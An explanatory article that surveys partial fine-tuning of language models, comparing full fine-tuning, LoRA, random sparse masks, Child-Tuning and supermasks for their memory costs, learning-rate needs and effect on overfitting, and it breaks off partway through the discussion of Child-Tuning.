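# Is it necessary to update all the parameters of a pretrained language model? Partial fine-tuning, hypothesis space and overfitting

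## What fine-tuning changes, and what it means to overfit

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular task or way of answering. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the network multiplies its inputs by. Most of them are in large matrices. Pretraining starts with random weights and adjusts all of them repeatedly until the model predicts ordinary text well. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, the leading models have more than a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens.

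Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, sometimes only a few thousand examples. Full fine-tuning, the usual method, still lets every weight change. The resulting weights are θ0 + Δ, where θ0 is the pretrained weights and Δ is the update. Thinking Machines considers it wasteful to use a terabit of weights to record what a gigabit or a megabit of data contains. If this is right, most of Δ could be zero, or Δ could follow some simple pattern, with little or no loss in performance. A further claim is that freezing most of the weights can improve the result by reducing overfitting.

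Two kinds of training produce Δ. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses supplied example outputs, such as worked solutions to maths problems, and raises the probability the model gives to each token in them. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the model's own outputs. The model attempts a problem several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward (say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and training makes the better attempts more probable. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) describes both as maximising the average of a signal R(x, y) over prompts x and outputs y. In SFT, the outputs come from a fixed set of demonstrations and R is the log-probability the model assigns to them. In RL, the outputs come from the current model, so they change during training, and R is the reward.

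### Overfitting and the generalisation gap

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 labelled film reviews to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. After one pass through the data, it classifies 88% of the training reviews correctly and 83% of reviews it has never seen. After ten passes, the figures are 99% and 80%. The generalisation gap, which is performance on the training data minus performance on unseen data from the same source, has grown from 5 points to 19. The model has overfitted, because its performance improved on the training data but got worse on unseen data. Overfitting also includes cases where performance on unseen data improves, but by less than on the training data. In the later passes, the model learned some details specific to those 1,000 reviews, such as a mislabelled example or a reviewer's pet phrase, that didn't help it classify others.

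A wide gap does not by itself make a model bad. Had the later passes raised test accuracy from 78% to 80%, the gap would still have widened, but the final model would have been the better one. A model that scores 70% on both sets has no gap but is worse than either of those models. So a fine-tuning method that shrinks the gap is an improvement only if test accuracy doesn't fall. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, use a relative gap, which is the gap divided by the error on unseen data. The film-review model's relative gap is 5/17, or 0.29, after one pass and 19/20, or 0.95, after ten. In RL, the training data are prompts, and the gap is the reward on those prompts minus the reward on new ones.

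Full fine-tuning often works on small datasets without strong regularization, even though it adjusts so many weights that overfitting seems likely. RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, has 355 million weights. Fine-tuning all of them on MRPC, a standard test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, with roughly 3,700 training examples, means adjusting about 96,000 weights per example. Aghajanyan and colleagues set out to explain why ordinary training often works in such cases.

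### The models a method can reach

The hypothesis space of a fine-tuning method is the set of models it could produce, which is θ0 + Δ for every Δ the method permits. Full fine-tuning permits any Δ, but three other methods restrict it.

One partial fine-tuning method uses a mask, a list with one entry per weight. A weight can change if its entry is 1 and keeps its pretrained value if its entry is 0. The trainable fraction is the number of trainable parameters divided by the total number in the model. In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) choose the mask at random before training, setting each entry to 1 with probability p, and match full fine-tuning on their benchmark.

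Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the pattern of the update instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each pretrained matrix W0 that they adapt and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

W = W0 + (α/r) BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the update. Every row of BA is a mixture of the r rows of A, so a small r limits the update to few independent patterns. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. Together, B and A contain r(d + k) numbers. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, the typical case in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), that is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. The reduction shrinks as the rank rises and reaches zero at rank 2,048.

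In the last method, Aghajanyan and colleagues train a short vector θd of d numbers and map it into the full weight space through a fixed random projection P, giving θ0 + P(θd). Each of the d numbers controls one random direction chosen in advance, so changing it shifts essentially every weight in the model at once, each by its own preset amount. Storing P in full for RoBERTa-large with d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes, so they use a structured random transform that can be applied without building the complete matrix. A mask is a special case of this projection, with P restricted to zeros and ones.

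For one 4096 by 4096 matrix the four methods compare as follows, with a mask chosen to match LoRA's count.

| Method | Permitted Δ | Trainable numbers | Entries that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | any | 16,777,216 | all, independently |
| Fixed mask, 1 weight in 256 | any value where the mask is 1, zero elsewhere | about 65,536 | 1 in 256, independently |
| LoRA, rank 8 | a product BA | 65,536 | all, in at most 8 independent patterns |
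| Random projection, d = 1,000 | a mixture of 1,000 fixed random directions | 1,000, for the whole model | all, in lockstep |

The mask and LoRA have the same number of trainable values but can produce quite different sets of models, so parameter count is only a rough measure of how much a method can do. The methods can also be combined. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) put fixed random matrices inside a low-rank update and train only the multipliers on those matrices. Every layer can share the same multipliers, so the whole update can depend on as few as 13 numbers.

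Partial fine-tuning shrinks the hypothesis space only if the mask that selects which weights to update stays fixed. In *Raise a Child in Large Language Model*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021) test one variant that redraws a random mask at every training step. Any weight may eventually change, so the hypothesis space is as large as in full fine-tuning. They defend this variant as a source of useful noise and claim a smaller hypothesis space only for their other variant, which picks its mask once.

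Freezing a weight is also different from pruning it, which means deleting it. A model fine-tuned with 99.9% of its weights frozen still computes with all of them, so it is no smaller or faster than before. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the word "mask" for pruning, since its mask removes parameters that are irrelevant or harmful to the model. Success with a freezing mask shows only that the frozen weights can keep their pretrained values, not that the model can do without them, as successful pruning would show.

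A smaller hypothesis space is expected to reduce overfitting because it contains fewer settings of the weights that fit a small training set by chance, and each new example rules out a larger share of the settings that remain. Wilson (2025) sets out this reasoning in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, but argues that the restriction is unnecessary and even undesirable, since it may also exclude the right answer. He instead proposes a large space with a soft preference for simple solutions. In one demonstration, he fits data with a second-order polynomial, a fifteenth-order polynomial, and a fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The penalised polynomial does as well as the others or better at every dataset size and level of complexity he tests.

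In fine-tuning, the counterpart to that penalty is a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights θ0, and Xu and colleagues list such a method among the earlier remedies for overfitting. So when training only a small fraction of the parameters reduces overfitting, a mild penalty of this kind might have done the same. Small hypothesis spaces come with mathematical guarantees about unseen data, but according to Wilson, so do large ones with a suitable preference for some hypotheses over others.

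### What it costs to train every weight

Much of the interest in partial fine-tuning comes from saving memory, not from avoiding overfitting. Training every weight takes a great deal of memory, mainly for the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. The common optimisers, Adam and its variant AdamW, keep two running averages for each weight they train. *ChunkFT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 18 bytes per weight, or 18 GB per billion weights: 2 bytes for the weight, 4 for a high-precision copy of it, 4 for its gradient (how the error responds to a change in that weight) and 4 for each of the two averages. *ZeRO* (2019) gives 16 bytes because it counts the gradient in half precision. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) also gives 16 bytes, as a rule of thumb, which is about 128 GB for a model of 8 billion weights.

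A frozen weight takes only 2 bytes of memory. By Liu and colleagues' formula, rank-8 LoRA on matrices 4,096 wide needs about 2.07 GB per billion weights, or under 17 GB for the same model.

The memory argument has weakened, though. ChunkFT trains the weights in rotation, one slice at a time, and keeps the optimizer state for the rest in CPU memory. In its leanest setting, it trained a 7-billion-weight model in 13.72 GB of GPU memory, while rank-16 LoRA used 13.68 GB and standard full fine-tuning ran out of memory. In the timing runs, ChunkFT took 4,480 seconds and LoRA took 3,653. With 34 slices, ChunkFT updated each weight on only about one step in 34.

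Sources disagree about whether LoRA reduces computation. Thinking Machines count the multiplications and find that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds as many as full fine-tuning per training pass, because it skips the gradient for the large matrix. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) state in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* that LoRA adds computation in training, and also in use unless one first merges BA into the weights. The Thinking Machines count is easy to check and looks right for software that skips that gradient.

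The clearest advantage of small updates is that they save storage, since full fine-tuning produces a complete new copy of the model. Hu and colleagues calculate that for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and takes up 350 GB, a hundred fully fine-tuned versions need 35 TB, while one base model with a hundred LoRA updates of 35 MB each needs about 354 GB. Many small updates can also share one machine. In *Scute* (2026), a single workstation graphics card serves 1,024 tenants from one base model, each with its own update of a few megabytes. According to eWeek's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*, Thinking Machines chose LoRA for its commercial fine-tuning service so that many training runs could also share one pool of computers.

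### Four senses of "necessary"

Whether it is necessary to update every weight depends on what the update is for, and the literature slides between four purposes.

The least demanding standard for partial fine-tuning is to match the test score of full fine-tuning. If training 1% of the weights and training all of them both give a score of 80% on unseen reviews, updating the other 99% was unnecessary for that score. The comparison is fair only if each method gets its own best settings. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate (the size of each training step) was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both handicaps one of them.

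Learning speed matters to someone short of examples or computing time. A restricted method might also reach 80%, but only after 3,000 examples where full fine-tuning needed 1,000. Thinking Machines distinguishes learning speed from capacity, since an update may be large enough to hold everything that matters in a dataset and still take longer to learn it.

A limited number of trainable parameters can store only a limited amount of information, so at some point they cannot absorb more data. Thinking Machines describes general agreement that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning on very large datasets, in settings that resemble pretraining. Few fine-tuning jobs are that large, so updating all the parameters could be necessary at that scale without mattering to most people who fine-tune models.

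The strictest goal for partial fine-tuning is to produce the same model as full fine-tuning. Even two full fine-tuning runs end with different weights if they see the data in a different order, so a more realistic goal is for the weights to change in the same kind of way and for the models to behave alike outside the test. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares the dominant directions of each weight matrix, those along which it acts most strongly, before and after training. LoRA introduced strong new directions that resembled none of the pretrained ones, and full fine-tuning did not. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes this finding as widely replicated and links it to forgetting, the loss through fine-tuning of abilities the pretrained model had. When researchers adjusted the strength of the new directions, the pretrained behaviour came back.

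## Random sparse subnetworks that match full fine-tuning

A simple way to test whether every weight needs training is to train a few chosen at random, freeze the rest, and compare test scores with full fine-tuning. Researchers had usually treated random selection as a weak baseline for other methods to beat, but Xu and Zhang found that most of this weakness disappears at a learning rate far higher than normal. On 11 language tasks, training a random 0.01% of a 13-billion-weight model at such a rate scored about as well as training all of it.

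### The lottery ticket idea

Xu and Zhang call their random subsets "winning tickets", a term from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2018 for networks that start from random weights. The hypothesis, as Retault and Berreby (2025) explain in *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, is that a large network contains small subnetworks that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone, in about the same number of steps. To find one, a researcher trains the whole network, deletes the weights that end up smallest, resets the remaining weights to their starting values and trains again. Repeating the process gives smaller tickets.

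Random masking of a pretrained model differs from the lottery ticket approach in three ways. The weights outside the chosen subnetwork stay in the model at their pretrained values. There is no search for a good subnetwork, since almost any random choice works. The update Δ also starts at zero in every position, so there can be no lucky initialization, as Retault and Berreby point out about a related method.

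### Drawing the mask and training under it

Random Masking draws its mask once, before training, with a coin toss for every weight in the matrices it covers. The coin comes up 1, for trainable, with probability p, whatever the training data and whatever the weight's value. For a weight matrix W, training minimises the usual loss over

W + S

where S starts at zero and can differ from zero only where the mask has a 1.

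Storing S as a full matrix would throw away the saving in memory, so Xu and Zhang store two short lists, one of positions and one of values, and use a sparse-matrix library for the arithmetic. Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, work out the cost for their own version of the method, SpaRTA. Each trainable weight needs two 16-bit integers for its row and column and four 16-bit numbers for its value, its gradient and Adam's two running averages. For a model of n weights with a trainable fraction k, that makes n + 6kn numbers of 16 bits, against 4n for full fine-tuning, so the method saves memory whenever k is below one half. With 1% of 7 billion weights trainable, it needs 14.8 GB against 56 GB. (Full fine-tuning looks cheaper here than in the usual estimates because Rios and colleagues hold everything in half precision.)

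The last step is to search for a learning rate, and Xu and Zhang's result depends on this search. They tried six rates, from 0.000001 to 0.1, for every combination of model, dataset and trainable fraction.

### Scores on the OPT models

The main tests used three of Meta's open OPT language models, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights. Eight of the 11 datasets come from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of reading and reasoning questions with short answers. The others are SST-2, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, and SQuAD and DROP, where it answers questions about a passage of text. Each model trained for five passes over 1,000 examples from each dataset, and each score is the average of three runs.

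Xu and Zhang masked only the query and value matrices, the parts of the attention layers that help determine which earlier tokens the model uses and what information it takes from them. They applied rank-8 LoRA to the same matrices. In models of this shape, those matrices hold at most about a sixth of the weights, so the method freezes more than 80% of the model before any random masking. The fractions below are shares of the whole model.

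| Trainable weights | OPT-125m | OPT-1.3b | OPT-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (full fine-tuning) | 62.36 | 70.16 | 75.82 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 62.04 | 70.81 | 75.86 |
| Random 10% | 63.29 | 71.67 | 76.57 |
| Random 0.1% | 62.06 | 70.88 | 75.83 |
| Random 0.01% | 60.59 | 70.34 | 76.06 |
| Random 0.001% | 57.03 | 66.68 | 75.15 |

The largest model loses very little even at 0.001%, while the 1.3-billion-weight model loses about 3.5 points there and the smallest loses more than five. Xu and Zhang conclude that larger models tolerate sparser masks. The pattern is more regular when measured by the number of trainable weights instead of the fraction. Roughly 130,000 weights make up 0.1% of the smallest model, 0.01% of the middle one and 0.001% of the largest, and with that many trainable weights all three score within 0.7 points of full fine-tuning. With about 13,000, the two smaller models lose 1.8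 and 3.5 points. Stahlberg, Lichtarge and Kumar (2024) reach a similar view in *Dynamic Subset Tuning*, using a different way of picking weights. In their tests on Google's T5 models, quality depended mainly on the absolute size of the subset.

Small differences between these averages are unreliable. On CB, one of the SuperGLUE datasets, the 13-billion-weight model scores 76.2 with a 5% mask and 89.3 with a 10% mask, a gap that only noise can sensibly explain. Without CB, full fine-tuning of that model averages 75.3 on the other ten datasets, compared with 74.8 for the 0.01% mask and 74.1 for the 0.001% mask, so the 0.01% mask loses its lead. On the 1.3-billion-weight model, the 0.01% mask still leads without CB, by 69.2 to 68.6. On WSC, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, most methods score exactly 63.5 with the two smaller models, which suggests that the models give the same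 answer to every question. Including a dataset on which nothing learns makes the methods' averages more alike. The masks come close to full fine-tuning, within about half a point at 0.01% on the largest model, but such small leads are no evidence that they beat it.

Xu and Zhang also fine-tuned Llama2, a 7-billion-weight model, on four of the datasets. With 0.001% of the weights trainable, it scored 95.5 on SST-2 against 94.7 for full fine-tuning, 88.0 against 87.0 on COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect), and 71.7 against 71.9 on WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). It did worse on RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), with 83.0 against 85.9. On images, scores dropped even with a larger share of the weights trainable. A vision model with 0.01% of its weights trainable classified satellite scenes with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 96.7% for full fine-tuning.

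Sparse masks can also fall behind full fine-tuning when there is more training data. Xu and Zhang trained the 1.3-billion-weight model on all 27,300 training examples of MultiRC, a set of questions about paragraphs. Full fine-tuning scored 81.2, a 0.1% mask 80.1, LoRA 78.3, a 0.01% mask 74.5 and a 0.001% mask 72.2. The 0.01% mask, which trains about 130,000 weights, was about seven points behind full fine-tuning here, although it had been ahead by 68.8 to 67.6 with only 1,000 examples. Xu and Zhang attribute this to larger datasets needing more parameters to fit. Difficulty evidently matters as well as size, because the 0.01% mask still matched full fine-tuning (95.4 against 95.1) on the full SST-2 set, which is more than twice as large as MultiRC but much easier.

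Scattering the trainable weights seems to help. With 0.01% of its weights trainable, the 13-billion-weight model scored 76.06 when Xu and Zhang scattered those weights and 73.73 when they made whole columns trainable. At 0.001%, the scores were 75.15 and 71.47. Each column of a weight matrix multiplies a single input feature, so a column mask lets training change how a layer treats only a few features, while scattered entries let it slightly change how the layer treats many.

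### Why sparse masks need large learning rates

Full fine-tuning of the 13-billion-weight model worked best at learning rates of 0.000001 to 0.00001. The best rate for a 10% mask was typically 0.00001, and it rose tenfold with each tenfold cut in the number of trainable weights, reaching 0.1 for a 0.001% mask. The trainable fraction multiplied by the best rate was therefore always about one millionth. A rate of 0.1 made the other methods diverge, so few researchers would think to try it. Anyone who trained a sparse random mask at an ordinary rate would have seen it fail and blamed the mask. When Xu and Zhang trained for longer at low rates, the scores kept rising. The sparse models had scored poorly because they were learning too slowly, not because they were overfitting.

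A toy case shows why. Take a linear model with four weights, all starting at zero, and a single data point x = (1, 1, 1, 1) with target y = 4. The prediction is the sum of the weights, and the loss is half the squared error:

½(4 − w1 − w2 − w3 − w4)²

With all four weights free, the loss has its largest curvature, 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, in the direction where they all increase equally. Gradient descent converges only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, which here is 0.5. With a rate of 0.25, it reaches the solution (1, 1, 1, 1) in one step, moving a distance of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 from the start.

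Freezing three of the weights at zero lowers the curvature to 1 and raises the limit on the learning rate to 2. The only solution is then w1 = 4, at a distance of 4 from the starting point. The earlier learning rate of 0.25 still converges, but each step removes only a quarter of the remaining error, so the prediction is about 3.05 after five steps. A learning rate of 1 reaches the solution in one step.

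Xu and Zhang prove a general version for linear regression with n data points and many more weights d than data points. Let X be the matrix of data, with one row per point, and let M be the diagonal matrix with the mask's zeros and ones on its diagonal. The curvatures of the masked problem are the eigenvalues λ1 ≥ λ2 ≥ … of MXᵀXM, divided by n. Their argument has three parts:

1. With high probability, each λi lies near p times the corresponding eigenvalue of XᵀX, the unmasked matrix. The possible error grows like √d, while the sum of the eigenvalues grows like d.
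2. Gradient descent converges from every starting point exactly when the learning rate is below 2n/λ1. As p shrinks, so does λ1, and the limit rises.
3. If the targets contain random noise of variance σ², the expected squared distance from the start to the solution is at least the sum of σ²/λi over the nonzero eigenvalues. Smaller eigenvalues therefore mean a more distant solution.

Measurements on the real models are consistent with this. With sparser masks, the largest curvature was smaller, and training ended further from the pretrained weights even though fewer weights had changed.

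Freezing coordinates removes directions, so the largest curvature over the remaining ones can only fall or stay the same. The lower measured curvature therefore doesn't show that the mask led training to a flatter region of the full model's loss. The extra distance is also partly automatic. In the linear model, gradient descent from zero with every weight free ends at the solution nearest to zero that fits the data, so a solution that uses only some of the weights can't be nearer.

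The first part of the theory also gives no information at the sparsities of most interest. With 13 billion weights, a mask that selects 0.001% of them, and 1,000 examples, the predicted largest eigenvalue is at most 1.3 × 10⁸ r², where r is the largest value a data entry can take. The theorem allows an error of about 10¹⁰ r², nearly 80 times as much. For masks that sparse, the case for lower curvature depends on the measurements and on the simple point about removing directions.

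The theory also concerns plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW. AdamW rescales gradients so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, however small its gradient. A shorter argument gives the same rule for AdamW. Updating a random 1% of the weights has about 1% of the effect on the loss that updating all of them would have, so equal progress per step needs a learning rate 100 times as high. This fits the OPT results, in which the product of the fraction of weights updated and the learning rate was constant.

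Xu and Zhang argue that a sparse mask rules out the solutions close to the pretrained weights, but that a good pretrained model has so many solutions that some further away can still be reached by changing only the few weights left free. A large learning rate lets training reach them. They also use this idea to explain why partial fine-tuning sometimes beats full fine-tuning on small datasets, arguing that it gives up redundant parameters in return for an easier optimisation problem. This competes with the explanation that a smaller hypothesis space overfits less, and the two are hard to tell apart from test scores alone.

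### Later tests of random subsets

Rios and colleagues at IBM spread the mask over nearly the whole model. They froze the embeddings and trained all of the small classification head, the final layer that turns the model's output into a label. On IMDB, a set of film reviews with 25,000 training examples, the 2-billion-weight model Gemma scored 96.9% with full fine-tuning, 96.7% with 5% or 0.5% of the weights trainable, and 96.3% with 0.05%. LoRA with about as many trainable weights as the 0.05% mask scored 96.5%. The 7-billion-weight model Mistral scored 97.4% with full fine-tuning and 97.3% with 0.05% of the weights trainable.

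These results are less impressive than they look because IMDB is a weak test. Training only the classification head already gives 93.6% on Gemma and 94.9% on Mistral, so full fine-tuning, masks and LoRA differ only within the last three points.

GLUE, a set of sentence-classification tasks, separates the methods better. On the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, a mask that left 0.048% of the weights trainable stayed within two points of full fine-tuning on all seven tasks. The small Gemma model did worse. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, it scored 63.6 with full fine-tuning (on a correlation scale), 59.9 with LoRA and 56.5 with a mask of 0.037%. Its scores on QNLI, a question-answering task, showed no clear trend, with 79.8% when 5% of the weights were trainable, 72.9% at 0.5% and 79.8% again at 0.037%. Training noise probably explains some of the other gaps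 as well.

Random masks also make it easier to combine models. Two random masks that each cover 1% of the weights overlap on only about 0.01% of them, so adding both updates to the same pretrained model causes little interference. Rios and colleagues tried this with only one pair, a sentiment model and a grammar model, keeping a separate head for each. The combined model scored 96.7% on sentiment and 84.4% on grammar, compared with 96.3% and 82.7% for the separate models.

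In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim, that any wide enough slice (a block of neighbouring rows or columns) of a pretrained weight matrix is a winning ticket. They give two reasons. First, when they cut a pretrained matrix into equal slices, the slices had almost identical eigenvalue spectra, so none was unusually weak or strong. Second, a pretrained model's features already vary mostly along the directions that a new task needs, so a slice of reasonable width will overlap with some of them.

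Kowsher and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with random masks that left 10% of the weights trainable at a time. This scored higher than full fine-tuning on SST-2 (96.11 against 95.03), QNLI (95.44 against 92.72) and RTE (88.29 against 81.12), and slightly lower on CoLA (65.70 against 65.92). But they redraw the mask at intervals during training, and weights keep their updates when they are frozen again. Ten such masks would together cover about 65% of the weights. The final model may therefore differ from the pretrained one in most of its weights, which is a much weaker restriction than Xu and Zhang's. Kowsher and colleagues also report results for 1% masks on four larger models, but give no full fine-tuning scores for comparison.

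Xu and Zhang lost accuracy with masks made of whole columns, while Kowsher and colleagues did well with whole rows and columns. This may be because Xu and Zhang kept their columns fixed, whereas Kowsher and colleagues' SliceFine method moves its slice every 500 steps. In their own comparison, moving slices consistently beat fixed ones.

LoRA also has redundant parameters. In *The Quest for Winning Tickets in Low-Rank Adapters*, Damirchi, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) apply random masks to LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A. If a mask keeps a row of B at zero, the same row of BA is zero, so that row of the pretrained matrix doesn't change. Masking a column of A does the same for a column. They use a small labelled sample to choose how much to mask in each layer. They rank the rows and columns of the pretrained matrix by importance and zero out the least important until accuracy drops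 below 90% of its original level. They then count the rows and columns left and draw that many at random, ignoring the ranking.

The resulting adapters had about the same accuracy as ordinary LoRA, with 82% fewer trainable parameters on average across the language tasks and 87% fewer at best. Damirchi and colleagues also prove that a randomly masked adapter can approximate any target adapter if it starts out wider than the target by a logarithmic factor. The theorem doesn't cover masking an adapter of the same width, so the evidence that this preserves accuracy is experimental.

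They also retested Xu and Zhang's 0.001% mask on newer models, where it did less well. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, the mask scored 76.0 on COPA against 90.0 for full fine-tuning, and 85.2 against 89.3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. On Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, it scored 70.2 on WSC against 80.0 but came within about two points of full fine-tuning on the other three tasks. The learning rate may again be part of the reason. Damirchi and colleagues report learning rates of 0.0001 to 0.005, while Xu and Zhang needed 0.05 for a mask this sparse on Llama2. If Damirchi and colleagues trained the random mask within their reported range, its learning rate was too low.

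### Do chosen masks beat random ones?

A random mask uses no information about the task, so choosing the weights more carefully should help. Retault and Berreby summarise several attempts. SIFT trains the weights with the largest gradients on the first batch of data. It matches full fine-tuning and LoRA on language understanding and Python programming, though its inventors note that random masks also do reasonably well. LT-SFT follows the lottery ticket recipe more closely. It fine-tunes the whole model, resets it, and then trains only the weights that changed most. In experiments with RoSA, which combines a sparse update with LoRA, masks chosen after a full run did better than masks chosen from gradients. Even a random mask beat LoRA on mathematical reasoning.

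Retault and Berreby trained SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, to name handwritten digits from images written out as rows of numbers. Its accuracy was at chance level before training and reached 99.05% when every weight was trained. They then pruned the update over several rounds until only 3.46% of the weights were trainable, and compared this pruned mask with a random mask of the same size. By the last round, the pruned mask's lead over the random one had almost disappeared. This was a single run with severe pruning, and they suspect that gentler settings would have favoured the pruned mask more.

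Damirchi and colleagues compared important and random rows and columns within LoRA on seven image datasets. Training only the most important ones gave an average accuracy of 81.48%, training the same number of random ones gave 81.78%, and full LoRA gave 81.42%. Freezing the important rows and columns and training the rest averaged 81.08%, with more trainable parameters. They conclude that the number of trainable weights in each layer matters, but their exact positions don't. Kowsher and colleagues similarly found that slices made of the most important, least important or random weights all gave nearly the same accuracy, as did slices taken from "winning" and "losing" lottery tickets.

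On this evidence, choosing which weights to train helps most after a full fine-tuning run, which partial fine-tuning is supposed to avoid. LT-SFT still saves storage, because the final update is small, but it saves no training time or memory. Choosing weights by their gradients takes less compute. Other options are to rank weights by Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's output depends on each weight and has been tested in small-data experiments, or to train the weights that an RL run changed.

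Choosing the mask from the training data also weakens the argument that sparse fine-tuning overfits less. A random mask fixes the hypothesis space in advance, but if the data determine the mask, the procedure could end at any model that some mask of that size allows, which is a far larger set. In an extreme case, Stahlberg and colleagues compute a full update at every step, keep the most significant changes up to a fixed fraction of the weights, and reset all other weights to their pretrained values. The final model differs from the pretrained one in a small, fixed number of weights, but those weights could be anywhere. With 0.01% of the weights changed, all but the smallest of the T5 models they tested stayed within 3% of full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE. This is good evidence that a small update is enough, but much weaker evidence that a small hypothesis space is enough.

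Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020), in *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 109 million weights, by deleting some of them and leaving the rest unchanged. They multiplied θ0 entry by entry by a mask of zeros and ones, and trained only this mask and a small final layer for each task. Such a mask is called a supermask. Unlike the masks above, it removes weights instead of freezing them.

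A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so Radiya-Dixit and Wang gave each weight a continuous score, with higher scores making a weight more likely to be kept. Training ignored the random sampling step when computing gradients for the scores. Deleting 1% to 40% of the weights this way reduced accuracy on GLUE only slightly. On MRPC, the paraphrase test, a supermask that deleted 40% of the weights in the more sensitive layers scored 86.6, compared with 89.4 for full fine-tuning.

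A random supermask would carry no information about the task, so a learned one has to outperform it. Learning a supermask also involves training many parameters, since every masked weight has its own trainable score. The method still supports Xu and Zhang's picture of a pretrained model surrounded by good solutions, some of them in unlikely places. Pretraining is essential, as Radiya-Dixit and Wang found many good supermasks, but only when they started from pretrained weights.

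### What random masks have not been through

In nearly all of these tests, the model produces a label, a choice between options or a short phrase. Rios and colleagues left out text generation because evaluating it usually requires human judges. Xu and Zhang warn that their method may struggle on complex tasks that need more expressive power. They present it as a tool for studying pretrained models and don't claim that it is the best way to fine-tune one. The full MultiRC result suggests that their warning applies even to tasks with short answers.

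The learning-rate search takes many training runs. Nine trainable fractions, three models and 11 datasets make 297 settings, and trying six rates for each takes 1,782 runs before any repeats. On Llama2, Xu and Zhang needed a finer search over 18 rates. The rule that the trainable fraction times the learning rate is about one millionth would have been a good starting point, since it holds there to within a factor of five, but an error that large can often ruin a run. A user with one dataset and one model might use less compute overall with LoRA, because its usual settings work.

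Random masks are also inefficient on graphics processors, which are fastest on contiguous blocks of numbers. The trainable weights are scattered, so the software has to look up each one separately. In Kowsher and colleagues' experiments, random masks took more time and memory than slices with the same number of trainable weights.

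## Experiments on small datasets: does updating fewer parameters reduce overfitting?

In theory, freezing weights reduces overfitting because a large model can fit a small dataset in many ways, some of which hold only by chance. Freezing most of the weights should rule out most of these chance fits while leaving enough good settings for training to find one.

A classifier that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of correctly labelling ten film reviews as positive or negative. Among a million such classifiers, about 977 would label all ten correctly, and we could not tell them apart from a good classifier using the training data alone. Among a thousand, about one would. Reducing the number of possible classifiers therefore removes nearly all the false fits, but it helps only if a good classifier is among those that remain. That depends on the pretrained model and on which weights are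 updated, so it has to be tested by experiment.

### Child-Tuning

Xu and colleagues made the clearest early case for the claim in 2021, with a method they call Child-Tuning. In ordinary gradient descent, the weights w change at step t by the gradient g times the learning rate η:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t)

Child-Tuning multiplies the gradient, entry by entry, by a mask M of zeros and ones:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(t) ⊙ M(t)

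The fixed variant chooses its mask once, before training, using Fisher information. This measures how strongly the probability that the model gives to the right answer depends on each weight. For weight i and a dataset D of inputs x and correct outputs y, Xu and colleagues estimate it as

F(i) = (1/|D|) Σ (∂ log p(y | x; w) / ∂w(i))²

with the sum running over the examples in D. Squaring each gradient before averaging matters. If four examples give a weight the gradients 2, −2, 2 and −2, the average gradient is zero, but the Fisher information is 4. A weight with a gradient of 1 on all four examples has a Fisher information of only 1. The measure therefore picks out weights that the answers are sensitive to, even if the examples pull them in opposite directions.

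Training updates only the 10%, 20% or 30% of weights with the highest values, and the rest keep their pretrained values. This restriction is mild. BERT-large, one of the models tested, has 340 million weights, so updating 10% of them still leaves 34 million free to change, or about 13,600 for each of the 2,500 training examples in RTE. The number of free parameters alone gives no reason to think the model couldn't memorise its training set.

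The other variant draws a new random mask at every step, including each weight with a probability p of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. This does not shrink the hypothesis space. With p = 0.2, a given weight is left out of all of the first 100 steps with a probability of 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion, so on average fewer than one of BERT-large's weights would not have been updated by then. Three passes over RTE take about 470 steps. Weights outside the current mask also keep moving, because the mask is applied to the gradient before the Adam optimiser averages gradients over time, and that average still includes gradients from earlier steps.

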